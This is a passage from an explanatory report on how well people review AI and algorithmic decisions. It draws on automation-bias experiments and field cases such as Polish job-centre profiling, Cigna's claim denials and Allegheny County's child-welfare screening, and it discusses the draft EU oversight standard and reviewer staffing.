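Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals would resist advice that discriminates. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy. Their experiment, which they ran in 2023, had three steps:

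1. A group of 528 people played the applicants. They added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back.
2. The researchers trained software to predict those results. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, while a "generic" version used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.
3. The professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with advice from one version or with none. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

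The researchers told professionals with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it just as much as others followed the fair version. Without any advice, the professionals had tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair version, and they favoured men with the generic version.

However, the professionals often ignored the system's advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was clearly better, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a system's advice, rather than automation bias. Both descriptions fit part of the evidence, because the advice still had enough influence to reverse the direction of discrimination across the group.

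A catch rate cannot measure this kind of failure, because choosing a man over a woman may be sensible in any one pair and the bias shows only in the totals. Most participants would also have earned more by following either version completely, which gave them a reason to go along with the bias. In interviews afterwards, 13 of them said they rarely learned whether decisions had turned out well and needed clearer guidance on when to override.

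An experiment at the University of Washington found a much higher rate of agreement. As described in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four were equally qualified, and details such as names and membership of student associations signalled their race. Participants first chose without advice, then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) gives the main result in its title.

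The 90% and 55% figures are compatible. In the Washington study, the qualified candidates were equally good, so their credentials gave people no reason to reject the recommendation. In the European experiment, the applicants differed in education, income and interview score, and the professionals had stated their own preferences before they began. People may defer most when they see no reason in the file to choose otherwise.

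### Advice from language models

Most of the systems in these experiments produced a category, a score or a mark on an image. A language model can instead produce several paragraphs of argument, and a reviewer may have to repeat much of the reasoning to find a mistake.

In an early trial, 50 American doctors worked through complex written cases, some with access to GPT-4 and others with only conventional resources. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little. They may have written poor prompts, or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. If they rejected correct suggestions, the problem was false overrides rather than missed errors.

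Two 2025 experiments, one with doctors in Pakistan who were trained in AI and one with school students, showed that a model's wrong advice can mislead people. The doctors were misled even though they could choose whether to consult the model.

Neither experiment measured a catch rate exactly. The doctors' scores reflect the quality of their reasoning over all the cases, and people can make mistakes that the AI didn't cause. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors who read breast images, counted a response as automation bias only if it matched the model's wrong suggestion. This stricter definition excludes unrelated mistakes, although some trainees would have given the same wrong answer unaided.

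There are still no experiments with the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and the ones that remain may be harder to notice than errors planted by researchers. According to the formula, if a better model cuts the error rate from 15% to 2% and reviewers still overrule 5% of its correct answers, review goes from reducing the total number of errors to increasing it.

In an opinion article for The Parliament Magazine, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers observe more hopefully that millions of people have easily spotted factual errors in ChatGPT's answers. But people know only about the errors they noticed, so their experience does not show what share they missed.

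### Why the output pulls people towards it

People's judgements tend to move towards a figure or answer they see before making up their minds, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Green and Chen measured this effect by comparing estimates for the same defendants from people who had seen the risk score and people who had not. On average, seeing the score moved estimates 61% of the way from the unaided estimate to the score. For example, if people would have put a defendant's risk at 30% without the score, and the score was 50%, those who saw it would say about 42%.

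Anchoring on a correct score is useful, which explains why the score made participants more accurate. But anchoring does harm when the score is wrong, and reviewers cannot easily avoid it in only those cases. In the mammogram experiment, suggestions that were too high moved inexperienced readers' ratings more than three times as far from the correct category as those of very experienced readers. A reader with a firm opinion of the image can weigh the suggestion against it.

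People can follow a system's wrong advice without believing that machines are superior. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. A credit officer might therefore defer just as readily to a senior colleague's wrong recommendation, and telling staff that "it's only a computer" may not help much.

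Warnings also have a limited effect. In the knee experiment, the system misled clinicians most often when it displayed a confidence of 25%, although the researchers had told them beforehand that such diagnoses were unreliable. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a similar result for chest X-rays, where clinicians followed incorrect advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

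Reviewers often don't notice when a system misleads them. The Beijing researchers interviewed 20 of their clinicians, and all denied that the AI had misled them. One thought its mistakes were obvious. Green and Chen's participants could judge fairly well how heavily they relied on the score, but not whether relying on it was wise. A reviewer who sincerely reports checking every case may still have missed many errors.

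### Rare errors and falling vigilance

If a system is wrong in 2% of cases, a reviewer may confirm dozens of correct outputs before seeing an error, and each one makes checking seem less necessary. A briefing by AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI system rarely errs and miss the few errors it makes. If the bank officers' catch rate fell from 60% to 30% for this reason, with software that was wrong in 2% of cases, the error rate after review would rise from 5.7% to 6.3%.

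The experiments offer little direct evidence on how rare errors affect reviewers because almost all of them use frequent errors. The system was wrong in 30% of the test mammograms, and in half of the cases in both language-model experiments from 2025. Testing rare errors would require much larger experiments. At an error rate of 2%, a radiologist who read 40 mammograms would see fewer than one wrong suggestion on average, and researchers would need 5,000 readings to observe 100. It is reasonable to expect that rare errors affect people who review AI decisions, but nobody has yet measured the size of the effect for credit or benefit decisions.

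Faster reading is only weak evidence that reviewers have stopped checking a system's output. In the mammogram experiment, according to RSNA, readers spent less and less time on each image as the session went on, but they may have been losing concentration or getting used to the software. In the knee experiment, clinicians without sports medicine training took 16 seconds per scan on their own and nine with the AI, but they were also far more accurate with it.

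Practice does not necessarily correct over-reliance either. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even when they received an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

### Explanations that persuade either way

Showing reviewers why a system reached its result can make a wrong output more convincing, even though it seems likely to help them catch errors. RSNA reports on an experiment in which radiologists and other physicians received AI advice with either a local explanation, which points to the image features behind a particular suggestion, or a global one, which shows more generally how the system reaches its conclusions.

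| AI advice | Accuracy with local explanations | Accuracy with global explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Neither kind of explanation enabled physicians to catch more than about a quarter of the errors. According to one of the researchers, local explanations made physicians trust the advice more quickly whether or not it was right. But they roughly halved the share of correct advice that physicians wrongly overrode, from about 15% to 7%. Local explanations would therefore produce fewer errors overall unless the system was wrong in more than three-quarters of cases.

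An American trial tested whether explanations helped clinicians who used an AI system with a built-in bias. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians in hospitals across 13 states judged nine written cases of patients with acute illness. The biased system reduced their accuracy to 61.7%, according to its sister site AuntMinnieEurope. When the system also explained its predictions, accuracy was 63.9%, an improvement that was not statistically significant.

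An explanation can be true and still support a wrong result. The bank's software could give "no income in March and April" as the reason for the translator's low score, which would be true but leave out the late-paid invoices. Sánchez adds that many explanation methods only approximate what the model did, and that different methods can give contradictory reasons for the same prediction.

### Tasks in which people and AI do well together

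Large trials with real patients have produced much better results than most of the laboratory studies. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each mammogram, the standard method. The AI reduced the reading workload by 44%, and the rate of cancers that surfaced between screenings was no worse. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, doctors using AI found growths called adenomas in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% for doctors without it.

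Sánchez, who reviews both trials, suggests that these systems help because they direct the doctor's attention to a particular spot, which is quick to inspect. A language model's diagnosis is much harder to verify because checking it takes nearly as much thought as making one's own. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the contrast between the knee scans and the mammogram categories. If it is right, a credit officer will probably review "these six invoices were paid late" better than "this applicant is a poor risk".

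The trials measured the outcome of the whole process, not how often doctors caught the AI's errors. A system that finds many additional cancers can improve the overall outcome even if doctors miss most of its mistakes. The overall outcome matters more to patients, but it cannot show whether the doctor's review contributes anything.

Reviewers can also lose the benefit of AI by relying on it too little. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, an experiment with radiologists and novices, raises this concern. Under-reliance is likely to do more harm than over-reliance with any accurate system, because correct outputs greatly outnumber wrong ones and reviewers have many more chances to override a correct output than to accept a wrong one.

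Results in medicine vary too much for a single catch rate to be meaningful. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review of 45 studies, found that AI tools improve clinicians' decisions in some cases but not others, often for unclear reasons.

### From the laboratory to the office

When researchers in a laboratory experiment show the same scan with and without AI, or decide at random who sees a risk score, they can attribute a difference in the answers to the system. They also know the right answer. Researchers using field data rarely have either advantage.

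Their percentages are much less likely to hold in other settings. A catch rate of 20% on mammograms with planted errors does not mean that credit officers catch 20% of wrong refusals. The mix of cases is also often artificial. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a set in which half of the mammograms came from women with cancer, whereas the Swedish trial found about six cancers per 1,000 women. How often people expect to find cancer affects how they look at the images.

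Professionals at work may do better or worse than participants in a study. A doctor responsible for a real patient has a stronger reason to be careful, and a case handler can phone an applicant or ask a colleague, which most experiments do not allow. But participants know that researchers are watching them, and they work for an hour or two rather than for years. Experiments also leave out the caseloads, targets and bonuses that influence reviewers in an organisation.

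Short experiments also cannot show how months of working with AI affect people's own skills. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI in the three months afterwards. Differences between the patients in the two periods could explain part of the fall. If using AI did cause it, reviewers could catch fewer of a system's mistakes over time, because noticing that a system has missed something requires the ability to find it without help.

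## What has happened when staff reviewed AI outputs at work?

Staff have usually approved what the computer recommended, and some lacked the time or information to do anything else. Polish job centres changed fewer than 4% of the results their software produced, and doctors at the American insurer Cigna reportedly spent about a second on each refusal. Workers on a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania disagreed with the software far more often and were more likely to reject a score when it was wrong.

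Some of this software is too simple to count as AI under most definitions. Poland's system used fixed scoring rules, and Cigna's compares the codes on a medical bill with a list. But the reviewers had the same job as a credit officer with an AI system, since each had to approve or reject a recommendation while many other cases waited.

### Unemployed people in Poland

Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories, called "profiles", which determined the help they could apply for. Nobody could appeal against their profile. Profile II gave the widest choice. Profile III, for people who seemed furthest from finding work, covered about 30% of the unemployed and gave access only to special programmes that hardly any job centre ran.

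The software scored the answers to 24 questions. It took eight answers from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview. The software then recommended a profile, which the counsellor could accept or change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people in 2014. Interviews that December took 5.2 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds a question. One short-staffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day at about seven minutes each, which left no time for anything else.

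Counsellors had to type a justification to change a profile, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. They could accept the recommendation without explanation. According to early ministry figures, counsellors had changed 0.58% of profiles, although almost half of them had used the option at least once. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) puts the share below 4%, so the common claim that staff changed fewer than one result in a hundred may hold only for the early period. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, counsellors rarely made changes because they lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

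Counsellors could also influence the result before the software produced it. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor entered "too much competition" for homeless people whose main problem was the lack of an address. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III, whatever the automatic score. None of this would appear in the override rate, because counsellors who picked answers to get a particular profile overruled the software without using the override option, sometimes to the applicant's disadvantage.

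It was also hard to say what a wrong profile was. The law required help to suit each person's needs, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry had adjusted the formula to put 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others, targets it later changed to 70% and 15%. The ministry had not estimated anyone's chances of finding work. Because the formula was designed to divide up a budget, a counsellor might well be right that a single mother in profile III needed training, even if the formula had worked as intended.

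Poland's audit office found the profiling system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, partly because it scored women differently from men. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because parliament had not specified in a statute which data the system could use, and the government abolished it in 2019. The tribunal's objection was procedural, so it did not decide whether the counsellors' review was adequate.

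### Medical bills at Cigna

Cigna's PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") system checks whether a patient's diagnosis is on a list of accepted reasons for a test or treatment. If it isn't, the system marks the bill for refusal. The patient has already had the test or treatment, so the decision is about who pays. Many American states require a doctor employed by the insurer to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

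In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported, with The Capitol Forum, that over two months of 2022 Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One of them refused 121,000 in that time. Former employees said that doctors signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

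The doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. The company also had a financial reason to keep the reviews short. It had previously paid many small bills because a proper review could cost more than the bill. PxDx let it refuse them cheaply. The former executive who helped create the system said that reviewing each one by hand would require many more doctors. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would take 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full-time for the two months.

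In one case, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test as medically unnecessary, although the test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previous record of a deficiency, even though such a record would have been hard to obtain without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal against a PxDx refusal. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals would have gone unchallenged.

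Nobody outside Cigna knows how many of the PxDx refusals were wrong. ProPublica later reported that a congressional committee had asked the company for documents, citing its Medicare Advantage plans, where about 80% of appealed refusals were overturned. That figure is a poor estimate of the PxDx error rate, because it covers requests for approval before treatment, and people with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal.

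Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In its reply to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

The lawsuit has not settled the dispute. In March 2025, a federal judge let part of it proceed but dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, with permission to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California also found that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. Cigna had stated that every PxDx refusal comes with a separate letter, and these three cases had none. The plaintiffs'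 mistake shows how little patients can learn about whether a person or a program refused their claim.

The ruling did not decide whether the doctors' review was lawful. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which the parties filed in August, shows that they were still questioning witnesses and that the court had scheduled the trial for November 2027.

### Prisoners in Catalonia

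Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi for more than a decade to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Staff consider the result when they decide on temporary leave and parole. Euronews (2024) reports that the system uses 43 risk factors and directly affected the cases of about 7,713 people as of 2022.

The staff do not have to follow the score, but their assessment seems to match it in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. The Eticas Foundation's *RisCanvi, an algorithm to predict whether a prisoner will commit a violent offence* suggests that staff accept the score by default. That is possible, but agreement alone does not prove it. Prison professionals supply much of the information behind the score, so it partly reflects what they already think of the prisoner.

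A judge deciding on parole typically receives a report that includes RisCanvi's conclusions and information from the prison. The report's value as a second check depends on how it was produced. If staff formed their opinion after seeing a high score, the judge may mistake the score and the opinion for two independent warnings.

The harm is difficult to measure because nobody can observe what a prisoner would have done if released. Eticas cites an official study of 410 prisoners who had temporary leave in 2010. Of those RisCanvi had rated a medium or high risk for violence, 42.7% did not reoffend. This figure is not an error rate, because a medium risk of violence does not make violence certain. The study also left out everyone the prisons had refused to release.

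Following the score may benefit some prisoners. ICREA's *Carlos Castillo Ocaranza*, a profile of a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, describes research that found the tool about as accurate as human experts and more lenient. If so, staff who always followed it would grant leave to some people they would otherwise have refused.

Staff also need an up-to-date score. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, either because nobody had done one or because the last one was more than six months old. Dribia Data Research audited the algorithm in *Informe Tiresias* (2024), and the Catalan government said it would update the algorithm in 2025.

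Prisons elsewhere in Spain use an older risk table for temporary leave. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) found that it gives the highest risk rating to prisoners from outside the EU who have no ties to Spain, even if they get the lowest possible score on everything else. The table also counts it against prisoners if they have not had leave before, so a reviewer who accepts a high score and refuses a first leave makes the next refusal more likely.

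### Arrests after a wrong facial recognition match

When American police have a picture of an unknown suspect, they can use facial recognition software to search a database for similar faces. An investigator then decides whether to pursue one of the people the software suggests. The investigator can reject every suggestion, and many departments forbid arrests based on a match alone.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Facial recognition software had matched his driving licence photograph to a poor image from the shop's security video. Police then showed a line-up containing the photograph to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. The contractor picked Williams, who spent about 30 hours in custody before prosecutors dropped the case.

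The police had time to look for other evidence, because more than a year passed between the theft and the arrest. The contractor's choice added little as a second opinion. Facial recognition finds people who look like the person in the picture, so anyone who compares the same picture with a line-up is likely to choose the person the software found. The passport experiments showed that people often choose wrongly from a list of similar faces.

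Three years later, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. They had again combined a facial recognition match with a photo line-up, which this time they showed to the victim. The woman in the security video was not visibly pregnant. Anyone comparing the video with Woodruff in person could have noticed the difference, but police decided to arrest her before any such comparison.

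Detroit paid Williams $300,000 in a 2024 settlement. It also agreed that its police would not arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition match, or because of a line-up that directly followed one, and would review earlier cases. The Washington Post's investigation *Arrested by AI* (2025) found that 15 of 23 police departments with detailed records had arrested people after a match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. The newspaper counted at least eight wrongful arrests nationwide.

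These cases cannot show how often investigators accept a wrong match, because a detective who notices that the ears are different and moves on to another lead produces no arrest and no news report. They do show that a written rule and plenty of time are not enough if investigators assume the match is correct and collect evidence to support it.

### Child welfare calls in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a screening tool for its child protection hotline in 2016. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate the family. The tool uses county records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. The worker does not have to follow the score, but the highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor approves an exception.

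A technical fault miscalculated some of the information behind the scores, so some families received a score that was too high or too low. Researchers could later work out what the tool should have shown and check how workers had responded to the errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. However, they did not catch every mistake.

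The workers had information from the call itself, which the tool lacked. A caller might describe a toddler alone in a flat at midnight, while the tool's data showed only that the family had little history with the county. Workers could also look up the family's records and ask the caller questions. A high score would look odd to them if the family's file was almost empty and the complaint was trivial.

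In *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, Ho and Burke (2022) reported for the Associated Press that child welfare workers disagreed with a screening algorithm's scores about a third of the time. Many of these disagreements reduced racial inequality. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) calculated that following the tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, compared with 9% under the workers' decisions. The effect on predictive accuracy was less clear.

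An unnecessary investigation can frighten a family and may lead the county to remove a child, while a missed case can leave a child in danger. The workers' performance did not establish whether the county should use such a tool at all. The county has kept using newer versions of the model, but in 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against people with disabilities.

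### Why departing from the output was harder than approving it

| Reviewers | Information besides the output | Time | How often they departed from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish counsellors | A short interview with fixed answers | About 5 minutes | 0.58% in early figures, below 4% in later research |
| Cigna doctors | Patient files, reportedly unopened | Reportedly 1.2 seconds | Unknown |
| Catalan prison staff | Their own knowledge of the prisoner | Unknown | Rarely |
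| American police | Witnesses, alibis and physical evidence | Often weeks or months | Unknown |
| Allegheny call workers | The call and the family's records | Long enough to question the caller | About a third of cases |

Automation bias probably played a part in all five cases, but it can hardly explain a 1.2-second review. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that research has concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected their working conditions. From the Polish case, the paper identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as factors that affect how well front-line staff oversee a system.

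Staff with heavy caseloads have little chance to find a reason to disagree with an output. A counsellor who suspects that a profile is wrong needs a longer conversation to be sure, but other people are waiting. The Polish government introduced profiling without hiring enough staff to carry it out.

Productivity targets make this worse when they reward speed and ignore mistakes. Cigna's scorecards counted the cases each doctor cleared, so a doctor who opened files would have looked slow. Polish job centres could earn extra money, some of it for staff bonuses, if they did well on efficiency indicators. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that this encouraged staff to offer programmes to the people most likely to succeed, which gave them little reason to move someone out of profile III.

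Having to justify only changes also encourages staff to approve results. If changing a result takes five minutes of typing and accepting it takes one click, a busy counsellor will change only obvious mistakes. But the Allegheny workers needed a supervisor's approval to override the highest scores, and they still departed from wrong scores more often than from correct ones. Extra paperwork therefore seems to be most harmful when reviewers have weak evidence of their own. Requiring staff to explain approvals too would remove the imbalance, though they could soon learn to paste in the same sentence each time.

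Prison staff, like a credit officer who overrides a refusal, risk blame for only one kind of mistake. If a prisoner committed a violent crime during leave, whoever went against the high score would draw attention, but nobody would notice a harmless person kept in prison. Detectives face a different pressure to accept a match, because it gives them a suspect and rejecting it would return them to an unsolved crime.

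In interviews for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), Allegheny workers also described organisational pressure about how they used the tool. Their clearest difference from the other staff was that they gathered fresh information in every case before making a decision, as part of their ordinary work. Cigna's doctors would have had to interrupt their ordinary work to do so. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the five organisations also differed in how difficult the decisions were and how often the software was wrong.

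An organisation can benefit from human review even if the reviewer changes nothing. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare vague promises of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their environmental record. They repeat an earlier warning that oversight policies can let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. At Cigna, a doctor's signature on the letter suggested that a doctor had considered the claim.

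### What a low override rate proves

The override rate is the share of all outputs that reviewers change. When a decision has only two possible results, it depends on the system's error rate, e, the catch rate, c, and the false override rate, f:

override rate = ec + (1 − e)f

Very different reviewers can therefore have the same override rate, as two invented offices show:

| | Office A | Office B |
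|---|---|---|
| System's error rate | 1% | 20% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 4% |
| False override rate | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Decisions still wrong after review | 0.2% | 19.4% |

The share of AI outputs that reviewers change doesn't by itself show how well they review. If an office changes 1% of outputs, its reviewers could be excellent and rarely find anything to correct, or they could miss almost every error.

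A low rate of changes is more informative alongside an estimate of how often the system is wrong, because reviewers cannot correct more outputs than they change. If 5% of Polish profiles were wrong, counsellors who changed 0.58% of all profiles corrected at most about 12% of the wrong ones. If they changed 4%, the other published figure, they could have corrected up to 80%. Neither figure includes counsellors who steered the result through the answers they entered.

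For Catalonia, we don't know what share of scores a careful expert would reject. If that share is small, good reviewers would also agree with the scores often. Cigna's override rate is unknown, but the reported review time of 1.2 seconds is stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than any override rate could be, because nobody can read a patient's file that quickly. The Allegheny study is more convincing than an override rate alone because it compared how workers responded to correct and incorrect scores.

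### Judges who override risk scores

Frequent overrides can also do harm. Since 2011, judges in Kentucky have had to consider a risk score when they decide whether a defendant can go home before trial. For defendants with a low or moderate score, the default recommendation is release without payment. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges were more likely to override this recommendation for Black defendants with a moderate score than for similar white defendants, who therefore had a better chance of going home without paying.

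Some of the inequality arose between courts. After the reform, judges in counties with a larger white population became more lenient than judges elsewhere, so white defendants benefited more from the reform. Checking each judge's decisions separately would miss this effect, because outcomes across the state could become less equal even if every judge treated the defendants in their own court alike.

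Albright's data cannot show what the judges were thinking, though the defendants' loss was the same whatever the reason. Some judges may have reacted to race itself, and others may have double-counted details that the score already included, as Green and Chen's participants did.

Reviewers can have a good reason for overrides that make predictions worse. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied judges in Virginia who received risk scores when sentencing people for serious crimes. Young defendants tended to have high scores because young people reoffend more often, but the judges systematically gave them more lenient sentences than the scores suggested. This was a mistake as a prediction of future crime, but the judges were also following a long tradition of punishing young people less severely, because a 19-year-old may deserve less blame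 than a 40-year-old for the same act.

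## How is a review process designed?

To design a review process, an organisation decides which mistakes it most needs to prevent, which cases staff will read, how long they will have for each one, and what they will see before they decide. Staff time is usually the tightest limit. An agency whose software recommends 3,000 benefit refusals a week needs about 33 full-time reviewers if each check takes 20 minutes. It can manage with far fewer by reviewing only some refusals, but it then needs to check a random sample of the rest to find the errors that the software makes with high confidence.

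The warehouse worker's claim is a good test of any review design, because payslips in the file prove two months of contributions that are missing from the agency's database.

### The draft European standard

Providers should eventually be able to follow a harmonised standard on human oversight, drafted as prEN 18229-3. The English draft came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page from the German standards institute DIN. The European standards bodies do not seem to have announced a result by early December.

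Following the draft does not yet give a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because the European Commission must first cite the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the first such citation on 19 October, for the standard on quality management. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the standards bodies' work more open.

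The draft costs at least €105.20, but DIN publishes its table of contents free of charge. Most steps in the agency's design have a counterpart among the headings:

| Step for the agency | Headings on the same topic in prEN 18229-3 |
|---|---|
| List the harms | Identification of risk scenarios |
| Set the time available to intervene | Reaction timeframe; technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention |
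| Choose which cases get review | Selection and documentation of measures; overload and conflict |
| Decide what the reviewer sees | Automation bias and human factors; interpretation of outputs |
| Define how to override | Disregard; override; reverse; safe state transition |
| Record decisions and learn from errors | Documentation; review of oversight assignments |

The headings give each clause's topic but not its requirements, so the agency cannot use this list to check whether its process would comply. According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. An agency that buys its software will therefore encounter the standard mostly through the provider's instructions, although the draft also has a section on measures that deployers carry out.

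### Harms and deadlines

A wrongful refusal does more damage the longer it goes uncorrected. Review can also harm people with valid claims by making them wait longer. The agency should record both harms, along with faults that could affect many claims at once. For instance, if the link to the employment database broke, the software might treat every applicant's record as empty and recommend refusing everyone.

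These harms call for different measures. The draft standard sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. If those names have their ordinary meaning, the agency could use all three. Senior handlers could re-examine a sample of last month's refusals and correct the wrong ones. An alert could hold any refusal when the file contains payslips for months missing from the database. A supervisor could watch the daily totals and stop the software if refusals suddenly doubled.

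The payslip alert would have helped the warehouse worker. A supervisor watching the totals would have missed the mistake, since one wrong refusal hardly changes them, and a monthly sample would probably have missed the claim or found it after the rent was due. Watching the totals works better for the broken database link. A supervisor would notice that problem within hours, while a handler working through one file at a time might need most of the day.

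The agency then works out how much time it has to intervene. If it must decide claims within 14 days and the software takes seconds, nearly the whole period is available for review. The agency must also decide what happens when the time runs out. If unread refusals go out on day 14, applicants bear the burden of every backlog. If the agency keeps the claim open and makes a provisional payment, it takes on much of that burden, and unlike applicants, it can hire more staff.

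### Approval before the decision, or checks afterwards

For high-risk uses, Spain's AI agency, AESIA, usually recommends that a person validate each action before it takes effect, even when there are many. It does "not particularly" recommend letting the system act first, with a person able to reverse the result later, because the effects on people's fundamental rights may be hard to undo.

One of its worked examples resembles the benefits agency. Software analyses families' applications for aid and proposes an amount, then an official reviews each application and sets the final amount. AESIA wants human approval first, mainly because of the decision's impact on the family and partly because the decision is not urgent. It also wants approval first for a smart insulin pump, where a doctor has to validate or adjust each dose.

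The argument is persuasive for refusals, because a back payment in June does little for someone who was evicted in March. It is weaker for approvals, where a delay hurts the applicant. The guide isn't binding, and it probably goes further than the AI Act. AESIA leaves the choice to the deployer, but the provider has to supply the technical means for it.

None of the three categories in the draft standard clearly covers a handler who approves every refusal, although an alert on every refusal would have the same effect. Until the final text is available, an agency is safer following AESIA's advice than relying on checks afterwards. It can calculate whether it has the resources to do so.

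### Thirty-three reviewers, or three minutes a case

Suppose a handler needs 20 minutes to read the form, compare the payslips with the database and check the calculation. Reviewing 3,000 recommended refusals a week then takes 1,000 hours. A full-time handler might have 30 hours a week for review, after meetings, phone calls and breaks, so the agency needs about 33 handlers at work each week. If each works 44 weeks a year, after holidays, illness and training, the agency must employ about 40.

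With five reviewers, the agency has 150 hours a week, or three minutes a case. In that time a reviewer can read the recommendation and see that the form is complete, but can't compare a year of payslips with a database. The agency could still truthfully say that a person approves every refusal. If the five reviewers spent 20 minutes on each file, they would get through 450 a week and leave 2,550 unread.

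Reviewers also seem to rely more on the system when they are short of time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in computational pathology, experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. AI advice moved their estimates about halfway from their own independent figure to the system's, and it had a stronger effect under time pressure.

A team of 33 would have no spare capacity. If five of them were ill for a week, the other 28 would finish 2,520 cases and leave 480 waiting. Since the full team can barely keep up with new refusals, it would never clear that backlog. A team of 36 could clear it in two weeks. The agency should decide in advance what to postpone or drop when it is short-staffed, because otherwise handlers will shorten their checks without saying so.

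### Which refusals to review

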